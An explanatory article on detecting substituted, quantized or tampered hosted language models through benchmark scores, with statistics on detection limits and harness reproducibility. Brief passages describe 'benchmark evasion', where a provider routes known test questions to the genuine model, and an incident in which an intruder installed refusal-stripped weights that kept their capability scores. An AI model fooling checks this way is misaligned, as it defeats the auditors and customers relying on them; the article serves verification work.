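# Using benchmark scores to detect a tampered or replaced AI model

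## What a benchmark check compares

A benchmark check tests whether a language model running on someone else's servers is the model its provider claims to run. The tester sends the service a standard set of questions, scores the answers and compares the result with the score the genuine model should get. A wide gap is a reason to look closer, because the provider may be serving a smaller or compressed model under the advertised name, an intruder may have altered the model, or the tester may have used the wrong settings. The check needs no cooperation from the provider and no special access, so almost anyone can run one, though interpreting the result takes more care.

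### From developer to customer

Training a language model produces its weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Google's Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion of them. Changing the weights produces a different model, even if the name stays the same. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell only access to the model. Others publish them, as Google does with Gemma, so any company with enough hardware can run the model and charge for it.

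A provider is a company that runs a model on its servers, and it may or may not be the model's developer. Customers connect through an API (application programming interface), the rules their software follows to send requests and get replies. An endpoint is a network address where a provider answers requests under a model's name, and one provider can have several for the same model. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* gives the example of DeepInfra, which offers Gemma 4 31B at a standard endpoint and another labelled "turbo".

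OpenRouter takes requests for many models and passes each request to a provider. By default, it picks the provider at random, with odds that depend on price, speed and reliability, and tries another if the request fails. Two identical questions sent a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' machines. Even a single developer may serve its models in several ways. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes Claude models running on three makes of chip and reaching customers through Anthropic's own API and two cloud companies.

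The customer sees only a model name, a price and the text that comes back. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token (a word or piece of a word) in its reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven services in March 2025, four of which returned no log probabilities. No service shows the customer the weights or the software that runs them. According to *AgentProv* (2026), the endpoint could be running the advertised model, a compressed variant, a cheaper model trained to imitate it, or a wrapper that forwards requests to some other published model. A provider can also use the cheaper substitute for only a fraction of requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response can reveal such a mixture. A benchmark score is appealing because it pools many responses.

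### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Capability benchmarks test what a model can do. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 science questions with four possible answers each. Refusal benchmarks such as HarmBench measure how often a model declines harmful requests. A model's score can change a lot on one type of benchmark while staying the same on the other.

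A harness is the software that puts the questions to the model, reads the answers and scores them. Two harnesses for the same benchmark can differ in ways that nobody notices until the scores disagree. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, compares several harnesses for GPQA Diamond. Their instructions differ in wording, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

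Temperature is one of the sampling parameters, the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next token. Suppose a model gives one token an 80% chance and a second token a 20% chance at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it picks the first about 94% of the time, and at 0 it always picks the first. Another common parameter, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the model chooses only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

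The score can also depend on the chat template, the format the provider's software uses to turn a conversation into the single string of text that a language model takes in. The template uses markers to show, for example, where the user's turn begins and ends, and it has to match the format the model saw in training. Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the reasons a provider's score can differ from the published one.

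Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. At 16 bits per weight, the 31 billion weights of Gemma 4 31B take up about 62 gigabytes; at 8 bits, they take up half that. Selling a quantized copy under the name of the full model is substitution, but quantization can also be legitimate. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers (one of the available values is "unknown"), and some developers release their models at low precision. Oliva (2026) notes in *Auto Exacto*, an OpenRouter post on ranking providers, that the official weights of the Kimi K2 model are 4-bit integers.

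### The four steps of the check

The tester first chooses a benchmark on which the genuine model and its likely stand-in would score differently. This matters more than difficulty, because a test that both models pass cannot distinguish them. The length of the answers also matters. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built a public tool for checking other companies' copies of its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the tool includes AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, because the long answers expose memory-handling bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks hide.

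The tester also needs a reference score, which is the score the genuine model should get. It can come from the developer's publications or from a test on a trusted copy. A published score is of little use without its settings. Moonshot's AIME 2025 reference of 98.4, for example, is an average over 32 runs at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, so a score measured with a quarter of that token limit is not comparable. If the weights are public, the tester can run the model and produce a reference under identical conditions. If the weights are secret, the reference has to come from the developer. If the developer is also the provider under suspicion, the tester can do little more than compare the service's current scores with its published or earlier ones.

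The tester has to ask the endpoint the same questions with the same harness and settings. On a router, the tester also has to name one provider's endpoint and switch off fallback to others, or the result is an average over several companies. Providers on OpenRouter may also silently ignore a parameter they do not support unless the request requires them to honour it. The tester also needs a rule for failed requests. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong, so an overloaded server made the model look less able. That was reasonable for comparing providers, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know which weights are running, because the score reflects both the server's reliability and the model's ability.

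Last, the tester judges the deviation (the measured score minus the reference) by a rule that should be set before the results come in. OpenRouter has described two such rules for its own monitoring. In Oliva's scheme, a provider is an outlier if it falls far from the median of all providers serving the same model. OpenRouter's documentation also describes a fixed threshold, two standard deviations below a baseline, which does not shift when other providers' scores change. The fixed threshold has an advantage here because if most providers install the same faulty software, the median falls too, which hides the fault. OpenRouter uses both rules to send requests away from endpoints that perform badly for any reason, and neither rule tests a model's identity.

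### Same weights, same score

The procedure relies on the assumption that the same weights at the same quantization should yield the same results. Clark (2025) writes in *Provider Variance*, another OpenRouter post, that this should be true in theory, but differences emerge in practice.

It helps to write down what a score depends on. Let w stand for the weights, c for the serving configuration (chips, software, template, sampling parameters) and h for the harness. On a benchmark of n questions, the expected score is

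S(w, c, h) = (1/n) × [p₁(w, c, h) + … + pₙ(w, c, h)],

where pᵢ is the probability that the reply to question i earns the mark. A single run lands somewhere near S. The tester has two such results and wants to learn whether w is the same in both.

The same weights w can produce different scores because c and h can change. When users reported odd benchmark scores for one of its models, Kimi traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong sampling parameters rather than to a different model.

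Different weights can also get the same score. Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one whose replies follow the same probability distribution as the genuine model's on every prompt. A benchmark score reduces that distribution to one average over a few hundred prompts, and many different models can have the same average. When Cai and colleagues measured 8-bit copies of five models, most scored close to the originals. Partial substitution shrinks the gap further. A provider that sends one request in ten to a model that scores 20 points lower reduces its expected score by only two points. Some changes also affect behavior that the benchmark doesn't test. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports a break-in in which an intruder installed weights that had lost nearly all their refusals but kept their capability scores. A matching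 score therefore rules out only replacements that would have scored lower on the test's questions.

### Five causes of a deviation

Chance always affects a benchmark score. Models pick tokens at random, and the software developer Simon Willison notes on his blog that they are not deterministic even at temperature 0. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant with 198 questions. Scores varied by that much even when Epoch AI kept every setting the same.

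A score discrepancy can come from the tester's own setup. This happens most easily with agentic benchmarks, which depend on both the model and a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and runs it through multi-step tasks). Anthropic traced one discrepancy in its scores to its test environment, which killed a task's container as soon as memory use exceeded the allotment, even if the spike was momentary and the run might otherwise have succeeded.

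A serving fault occurs when a provider has the right weights but runs them incorrectly by mistake. One of the bugs in Anthropic's postmortem occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the degradation that users were reporting. Moonshot calls such problems "engineering implementation deviations", as distinct from defects in the model itself.

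An authorised update or routing decision changes what the customer gets, with notice or consent. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that requests tagged "priority" would use a new Fast mode, without customers having to change their software. OpenAI also promises to email affected customers when it retires a model. On a router, customers can list several acceptable models and ask for whichever is fastest, so a reply from the second model on the list is still what they asked for.

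The remaining possibilities are substitution and tampering. Substitution means serving a different model, or a compressed version, under the advertised name. Tampering means making an unauthorised or undisclosed change to the weights. Disclosure is largely what distinguishes these from an authorised change. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that reroutes requests to a differently trained variant when its servers are busy. The intent may be harmless, but if the provider doesn't disclose the switch, the customer is still paying for one model and getting another.

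A score cannot distinguish these causes, because each one only raises or lowers it, and several can act at once. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial resellers, treats a difference in behaviour as showing only that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official one. It requires separate evidence before describing the model as a different one, and even then draws no conclusion about what the operator intended.

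### Why someone would change the model

Intent still matters because it affects which deviations to expect. The most commonly suspected motive is saving money. Replacing a 405-billion-weight model with a 70-billion-weight one saves a good deal of hardware and tends to lower scores on hard questions, so a benchmark check has a fair chance of detecting it. People disagree about how often providers do this deliberately. Clark writes that OpenRouter does not believe any of its providers has ever intentionally compromised quality. He has seen more of their traffic than most people, but they are also his company's business partners.

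An attacker who breaks into a provider's servers might want a model that no longer refuses certain requests, and has good reason to leave ordinary performance intact. A saboteur wants the service to do damage or to fail. Crude sabotage would immediately lower a general benchmark score, but sabotage confined to one narrow kind of task might not change it.

A provider that has substituted a model, for whatever reason, can hide this by recognising well-known benchmark questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues call this tactic benchmark evasion. The tester then gets an accurate score for the genuine model, even though other customers get the substitute.

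### Who runs these checks

Customers run benchmark checks when choosing a provider or when a service seems to have got worse, usually on a budget that allows few repetitions. Routers have more data and an ongoing reason to check. OpenRouter runs GPQA Diamond and a customer-service benchmark from the tau-bench family on a recurring schedule, using the same configuration for every provider. Its public results page listed 145 models for GPQA Diamond after a run on 6 November 2026.

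Developers of open models check other companies' copies because a badly run copy damages the model's reputation. They can compare those copies with the original weights, which are the best possible reference. They may also have a commercial stake. Moonshot, for example, presents its Kimi verifier as a way to choose among vendors, and it sells access to the same models itself.

Researchers, unlike customers, can set up endpoints where they already know which model is running. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts a false positive when the test rejects an endpoint that serves the claimed model under the reference configuration, and a true positive when it rejects one that serves a full substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds the requirement that a test should flag a replaced model but not an honest provider that has only adjusted its sampling settings.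 Any benchmark check should meet this requirement too.

Outside auditors are often in a worse position than any of these. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), they typically work after the fact through a fixed user interface, and they cannot control prompts or sampling or see internal logs. An auditor who cannot choose the prompts cannot run a benchmark and has to rely on replies the service has already given.

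## How large a difference must be to count

A difference in scores is evidence that the weights differ only if chance and ordinary differences between servers would rarely produce one that large. The statistical methods for judging chance are decades old, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts them to language-model benchmarks.

### The noise in a single score

When a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

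SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far one run tends to land from the model's long-run average. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the score of a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of runs should land within 1.96 standard errors of the average, or 5.6 points either way.

The reference score is usually noisy too. If the tester runs a trusted copy once and the endpoint once, the variances (the squared standard errors) add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.8, or about 4.0 points. Two runs of the same model would then differ by more than 7.9 points about one time in twenty. Chance alone fairly often produces a 5-point drop on one pass through GPQA Diamond.

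These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is less accurate for smaller benchmarks. If a model solves all 30 problems of AIME 2025, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could easily make a mistake on a second run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such error bars are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as AIME and GPQA Diamond, and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives.

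The standard error also includes a kind of noise that doesn't matter for an identity check. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Data noise matters to someone who wants to know how good a model is at science, because another 198 questions might have been easier. The tester here only wants to know whether the endpoint scores what the genuine model would score on these 198. If pᵢ is again the chance of getting question i right, prediction noise alone gives the score a variance of

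[p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)]/n²,

which is never more than p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal if the model has an 80% chance on every question. If it always gets 158 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong, its score never changes. Real models fall somewhere in between, so 2.8 points is an upper limit on the chance variation in this kind of check.

The same distinction applies to related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Miller found that allowing for these clusters triples the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In one case in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the correction raises the number of questions needed to separate two models from 432 to 13,621. But the correction is for data noise, so it isn't needed on a fixed set of questions as long as the endpoint's replies are independent of each other. A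 server fault that spoils an hour of replies would break that assumption, which is a reason to spread the requests over time.

### How many answers a small drop takes

Before running anything, the tester can work out how small a drop the check is able to detect. This takes two choices. The first is the false-alarm rate, conventionally 5%, which means flagging any difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. The second is the power, the probability of flagging a real drop of a given size, conventionally 80%. The measured difference scatters around the real drop d, and for 80% of that scatter to fall beyond the threshold, d has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. So

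d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

and solving for n gives the number of questions for each endpoint:

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)/d².

At 80% accuracy, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 250 questions, a 5-point drop about 1,000, and a 2-point drop about 6,270 (7.84 × 0.32/0.0004). Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions needed. If a provider substitutes the model on only one request in ten, the drop shrinks to a tenth and the test needs a hundred times as many questions. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asked once at each endpoint, the smallest drop the tester can expect to detect is about 11 points.

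A tester who only cares about drops in score can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces 6,270 to about 4,950. But this test will never flag an endpoint that scores suspiciously high, and a different model can score higher as well as lower.

Benchmark publishers could state the detection limit so that testers don't have to work it out. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks, does this for its comparisons between models. The limits range from 0.8 to 8.7 points depending on the benchmark.

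### Comparing answers question by question

The formula for n treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. If the reference copy and the endpoint answer the same questions and the tester keeps the individual results, a paired comparison works better. Let b be the number of questions that the reference copy gets right and the endpoint gets wrong, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The difference in score is (b − c)/n. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, which removes most of the effect of the question set's difficulty.

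Suppose the same model is behind both endpoints. A question that it answers correctly with probability pᵢ lands in b with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and in c with probability (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ, which is the same number. Whatever the difficulty of the question, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. McNemar's test, published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, checks whether the disagreements are more lopsided than coin tosses would be. It computes

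(b − c)²/(b + c)

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

For example, a reference copy and an endpoint might answer the same 1,570 questions, with one right and the other wrong on 126 of them, or 8%. If the reference copy is right on 79 of those and the endpoint on 47, the endpoint scores 2 points lower. McNemar's statistic is 32²/126, or 8.1, and a split that uneven would occur only about 4 times in 1,000 if the two were equally accurate. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points at 80% accuracy, so the same 2-point drop would not be significant.

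If D is the share of questions on which the endpoints disagree, the number of questions needed is

n = 7.84 × D/d².

With D at 8% and a drop of 2 points, this gives about 1,570 questions, a quarter of the unpaired figure. The saving is larger when D is smaller. In a reanalysis of 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Those comparisons were between different models, which disagree more often than two copies of the same model.

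*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) is the most direct application of McNemar's test to degraded models. It compares several open models with their compressed copies on 25,282 questions at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B with unchanged weights disagreed with its own earlier results on 1.3% of questions when simply rerun, and on up to 2.8% when run on a different chip or with different serving software. Most quantized copies disagreed with the original on 3% to 13%. An 8% disagreement rate is therefore realistic at temperature 0, but sampling raises it quickly. At a temperature of only 0.3, repeat runs on one benchmark differed on about 20% of questions, which would raise the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point drop to 3,920.

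Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version of the test, which counts coin-toss probabilities directly and avoids the normal approximation. That is the better choice for small benchmarks, where there may be only a dozen disagreements. They also give three ways to combine several benchmarks:

- The pooled test adds up all the disagreements, which works best when the damage is spread evenly.
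- The max-drop test looks at the worst benchmark and allows for the fact that it was picked for being the worst.
- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values (the probabilities of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed).

The choice of test matters when a modification harms only one skill. One 8-bit copy of Llama lost 0.11 points overall. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, which is not statistically significant, while the max-drop test gave 0.014.

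Their headline result is the detection of a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-weight Llama model, on 20,282 questions. I'd treat it with some caution.

The rule flags a model when any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The smallest of the three p-values was 0.025, which would miss the 0.017 threshold required after correcting for three tests. At the observed disagreement rate, the design has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.36 points, which is still far smaller than a single small benchmark can detect.

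Questions on which the endpoints always agree do not help tell them apart, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving them out. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This cut the set from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements with a 4-bit copy. The filter suits light compression. It is less suited to detecting a much weaker substitute, because it removes the questions that the genuine model always gets right, and the substitute would fail many of those.

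### Asking each question many times

A tester can also reduce the noise by asking each question repeatedly and averaging the results. A label such as avg@32 means that each question was asked 32 times. With K answers per question, the prediction variance falls by a factor of K. Kimi's reference score of 98.4 on AIME 2025 averages 32 runs of 30 questions, or 960 answers. A single run at that accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, and one mistake lowers the score by 3.3 points. Averaging 32 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points.

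In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.) The improvement levels off because averaging can't remove data noise. An identity check on a fixed set of questions has no data noise, so under the same assumptions about difficulty, taking ten answers instead of one lowers the detectable drop from 11.5 points to 3.6, and more repeats keep lowering it.

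The 6,270 questions needed to detect a 2-point drop can therefore be 6,270 answers to a smaller set of repeated questions. Running the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 32 times produces 6,336 answers. However, the precision applies only to those 198 questions, so a substitute that matches the genuine model on them will pass no matter how often the tester repeats them.

Pairing and averaging reduce the difference needed for significance much more together than either does alone. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models at around 50% accuracy need to differ by 11 points with neither technique, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

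Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of prediction noise. Doing so can change the average score, and it can turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which increases data noise. The change in average score rules out this method if the reference is a published score at temperature 1, but it matters less if the tester runs both endpoints at temperature 0. The objection about data noise hardly applies to a fixed set of questions.

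### When honest deployments differ

So far, the only source of variation has been the model's own randomness. But each serving configuration also has its own expected score. Let τ be the standard deviation of those expected scores across honest deployments of the same weights. If the reference is the average of many such deployments, and the endpoint under test gives N answers, the deviation for an honest endpoint has a standard deviation of

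√(τ² + p(1 − p)/N).

Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. The table shows how large a deviation must be to be significant at the 5% level when accuracy is 80%.

| Answers from the endpoint | τ = 0 | τ = 1 point | τ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| 1,570 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 6,270 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

If the scores of honest deployments have a standard deviation of 3 points, a drop of less than about 6 points isn't significant, however many questions the benchmark has. The true drop must be 8.4 points (2.8 × 3) for the test to detect it 80% of the time. If the reference score comes from a single deployment, that score also deviates from the average, which raises the smallest significant drop from 5.9 to 8.3 points.

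Pairing doesn't help with this, because McNemar's test detects any systematic difference between two endpoints, including a difference in software. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) served three models of roughly a billion weights each through five common software frameworks on the same type of graphics card. At temperature 0, Alibaba's Qwen model shifted by an average of 2.5 points between two frameworks that had loaded identical weights, and paired tests found significant differences on 10 of 11 measures. The differences were real, but they weren't evidence of replaced weights.

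The right value of τ varies a great deal, so a tester has to estimate it for each model and benchmark. Google's Gemma model, in the same experiment, never shifted by more than 1 point on average. The unchanged Llama model that Kübler and colleagues tested stayed within 0.14 points of its baseline through every change of hardware and software. But *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports a spread of 16.6 points between serving frameworks for one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Token Arena* (2026) reports scores from 41.5 to 51.0 on AIME 2025 across 19 commercial endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, though some of them served compressed versions.

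A standard deviation estimated from only a few deployments is uncertain, so the threshold has to be higher. If a tester measures five trusted deployments and finds a standard deviation of 3 points, the usual correction for small samples raises the threshold from 5.9 to about 9.1 points. With 19 deployments and the same standard deviation, the threshold is about 6.5 points. If the provider discloses its chips and software, running the reference model on the same ones often lowers the threshold with less effort than measuring more deployments.

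### False alarms from repeated tests

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, checking an unchanged endpoint every week for a year gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms also accumulate across endpoints. OpenRouter's threshold of two standard deviations below a baseline would flag about 2.3% of healthy endpoints if scores followed a normal distribution. At that rate, checking one endpoint for each of the 145 models on OpenRouter's GPQA Diamond page would produce about three false alarms per round.

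The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, and keeping the same power takes 2.11 times as many questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 5% × rank / M, and flags the endpoints with that p-value or a smaller one. On average, this keeps the share of false alarms among the flagged endpoints below 5%, which is a sensible target for a router that will follow up on each one anyway.

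If a tester monitors an endpoint continuously and stops as soon as the result is significant, even an endpoint serving the correct model will eventually fail, because each new answer gives random variation another chance to cross the significance threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard solution, in which the tester updates a running statistic with each result and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold set to limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period. In Kotawala's example, a test that remains valid whenever the tester stops requires 2.15 times as many questions as a single test of fixed size.

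*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months, used a more practical rule. It flagged a change only when the change was large both in absolute terms and compared with that endpoint's past variation. Testing each reading separately at the 5% level would have produced around 27,000 alarms by chance. The rule produced 37 suspected changes, but the researchers had no way to confirm how many were real.

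Testing a flagged endpoint again with fresh answers also reduces false alarms caused by chance. An unchanged endpoint will fail two independent tests at the 5% level with a probability of at most 1 in 400. But a deviation caused by an unusual chip or chat template will appear in the second test too, so retesting is not a reason to change τ.

### Showing that two scores match

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that an endpoint is unchanged, because a small test can miss a real difference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ran a 200-question test on four chat models, using three accounts for each. It found standard deviations between accounts of 0.26 to 1.83 points and no significant differences. It concludes only that there were no large or statistically reliable differences, so small ones are still possible.

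Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first declares a margin m, the largest acceptable difference, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the real difference is m or more in either direction. At the 5% level, the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the endpoint and the reference copy differ on 16 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, with the reference copy right on 9 and the endpoint right on 7. The endpoint scores 1 point lower, which is far from statistically significant. But the test can't establish equivalence, because the 90% interval for the drop runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points and extends beyond the margin. With 1,570 questions and disagreements split 66 to 60, the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.6 points, so the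 endpoint passes.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions this takes, using 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. For 80% power when the true difference is zero, the formula is

n = 6.18 × D/m².

At typical disagreement rates, showing that two models score within 2 points of each other takes 749 questions on the GPQA family of benchmarks and 2,164 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. MMLU takes more, although it is easier, because compressed models disagree with their originals on 14% of its questions, against 4.8% for GPQA. At the 4.8% rate, a single pass through GPQA Diamond could establish equivalence only to within about 3.9 points. About 71% of the comparisons in Singh's collection had too little data to show either a difference or equivalence within 2 points.

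Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly by comparing it with the disagreement between human raters. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points, and four models' scores differed significantly between the languages but still counted as equivalent. For an identity check, the margin has to be smaller than the drop in score that the most likely substitute would cause. It also has to be larger than the normal variation between honest deployments, or honest providers will fail. If a substitute would score 4 points lower and τ is 3, no margin meets both conditions, and the tester needs a different benchmark.

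In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. A tester could therefore use the disagreement rate as a sign of changed weights. In the Amazon study, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy but disagreed with the original on 8.7% of questions, about three times the highest rate for unchanged weights. The tester would need a baseline for the same model, since 8-bit copies of the 70-billion-weight Llama disagreed with their original on only 3.2% to 4.2% of questions. Software can also raise the rate. *The Silent Hyperparameter* found that serving frameworks running the same model often disagreed on far more questions than the difference in their scores suggested.

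## How well published scores can be reproduced

The cheapest reference score is one that somebody has already published, either in a model card (the document a developer releases with a model) or on a leaderboard. A published number brings its own error, because whoever produced it used their own harness and settings. Suppose it came from the genuine weights w with serving configuration c₀ and harness h₀, and the tester measures an endpoint with weights w′, configuration c and harness h. Apart from chance, the deviation is

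[S(w′, c, h) − S(w, c, h)] + [S(w, c, h) − S(w, c₀, h₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of changed weights, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the reproduction error, which is present even for an endpoint running the original model. A published score is useful as a reference only if the tester knows this error is small compared with the drop a substitute model would cause.

### How closely outside testers match developers

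Published scores on GPQA Diamond can usually be reproduced with little error. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own runs for eight models, each from a different developer. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (69.8 published, 67 measured), and none was statistically significant.

The comparison could not reliably have detected a modest exaggeration of any one model's score. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, and with a standard error of 2.7 points, the test misses a 5-point exaggeration slightly more than half the time. Pooling the models gives a tighter limit. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and these were on average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point. Developers are therefore unlikely to have inflated their scores by more than 3 points on average.

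MMLU shows larger errors. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) compares developers' scores with new runs on HELM, Stanford's own harness. Mistral 7B scored 56.6 in the new run, down from a published 60.1, while Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 58.4, up from 56.7. Across 13 of the models, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, so chance accounts for little of that. A tester who used a published MMLU score as the reference for a similar model would need a deviation of about 3.5 points to treat it as evidence of tampering or replacement, however many questions the endpoint answered.

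### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users noticed a much larger error on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three harnesses determined the models' answers in three different ways.

MMLU questions have four options, labelled A to D. The original code, from the Berkeley team that created the benchmark, compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters and chose the highest. HELM let the model write its answer and gave credit only for the correct letter. If the model's most likely next word was something else, such as "Zygote", it got no credit, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. The leaderboard used a harness from the research group EleutherAI, which compared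 the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text.

The prompts also differed slightly. EleutherAI's prompt left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
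| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

No fixed correction converts the scores in one column into those in another. With EleutherAI's harness, LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower than with the other two implementations, LLaMA-7B scored about the same, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to guessing with the other two, scored 7 points higher. The harness also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. Hugging Face points out that someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and scored it this way would have concluded that the training had failed. Someone checking an endpoint this way would have wrongly concluded that the provider had swapped the model.

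EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote the MMLU code to match the original. Users in a Hugging Face discussion also found a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which had lowered the scores of the LLaMA models in particular. With the fixes, LLaMA-65B scored about 63.

Even specifying the exact version of the code did not always make a score reproducible. A user called win7785 ran LLaMA-7B with the version that the leaderboard's staff had specified and got 35.6, but the leaderboard had shown 38.3 (*Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*). A 2.7-point gap on the same 14,000 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

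### Prompts, answer formats and question sets

Harnesses still differ, though the consequences for simple benchmarks have shrunk. Epoch AI compared how four of them put GPQA Diamond to a model.

| Harness | Default temperature | Instruction about the answer | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | 0 (for models behind an API) | Think step by step | None |
| OpenAI simple-evals | 0.5 | Think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model |
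| OpenAI gpt-oss | 1.0 | Give the final answer as a letter | None |
| Groq openbench | 0.5 | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." |

A system message is a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. Epoch AI's gpt-oss runs scored between 74% and 80%, a spread within the range of chance, and Epoch AI considers the prompt a minor matter for current reasoning models on a benchmark this simple. Older models were more sensitive to the prompt, so MMLU testers usually put five worked examples before each question to show the expected format. Harnesses can present these examples in different orders, which may also affect scores.

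The harness then extracts the answer from the reply. For GPQA Diamond, it usually searches for a fixed text pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected format may get no credit. Other benchmarks use a second language model. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, uses one to grade answers, and tau-bench uses one to play the customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can have a sizeable effect on scores, so the tester has to match both models to reproduce a reference score.

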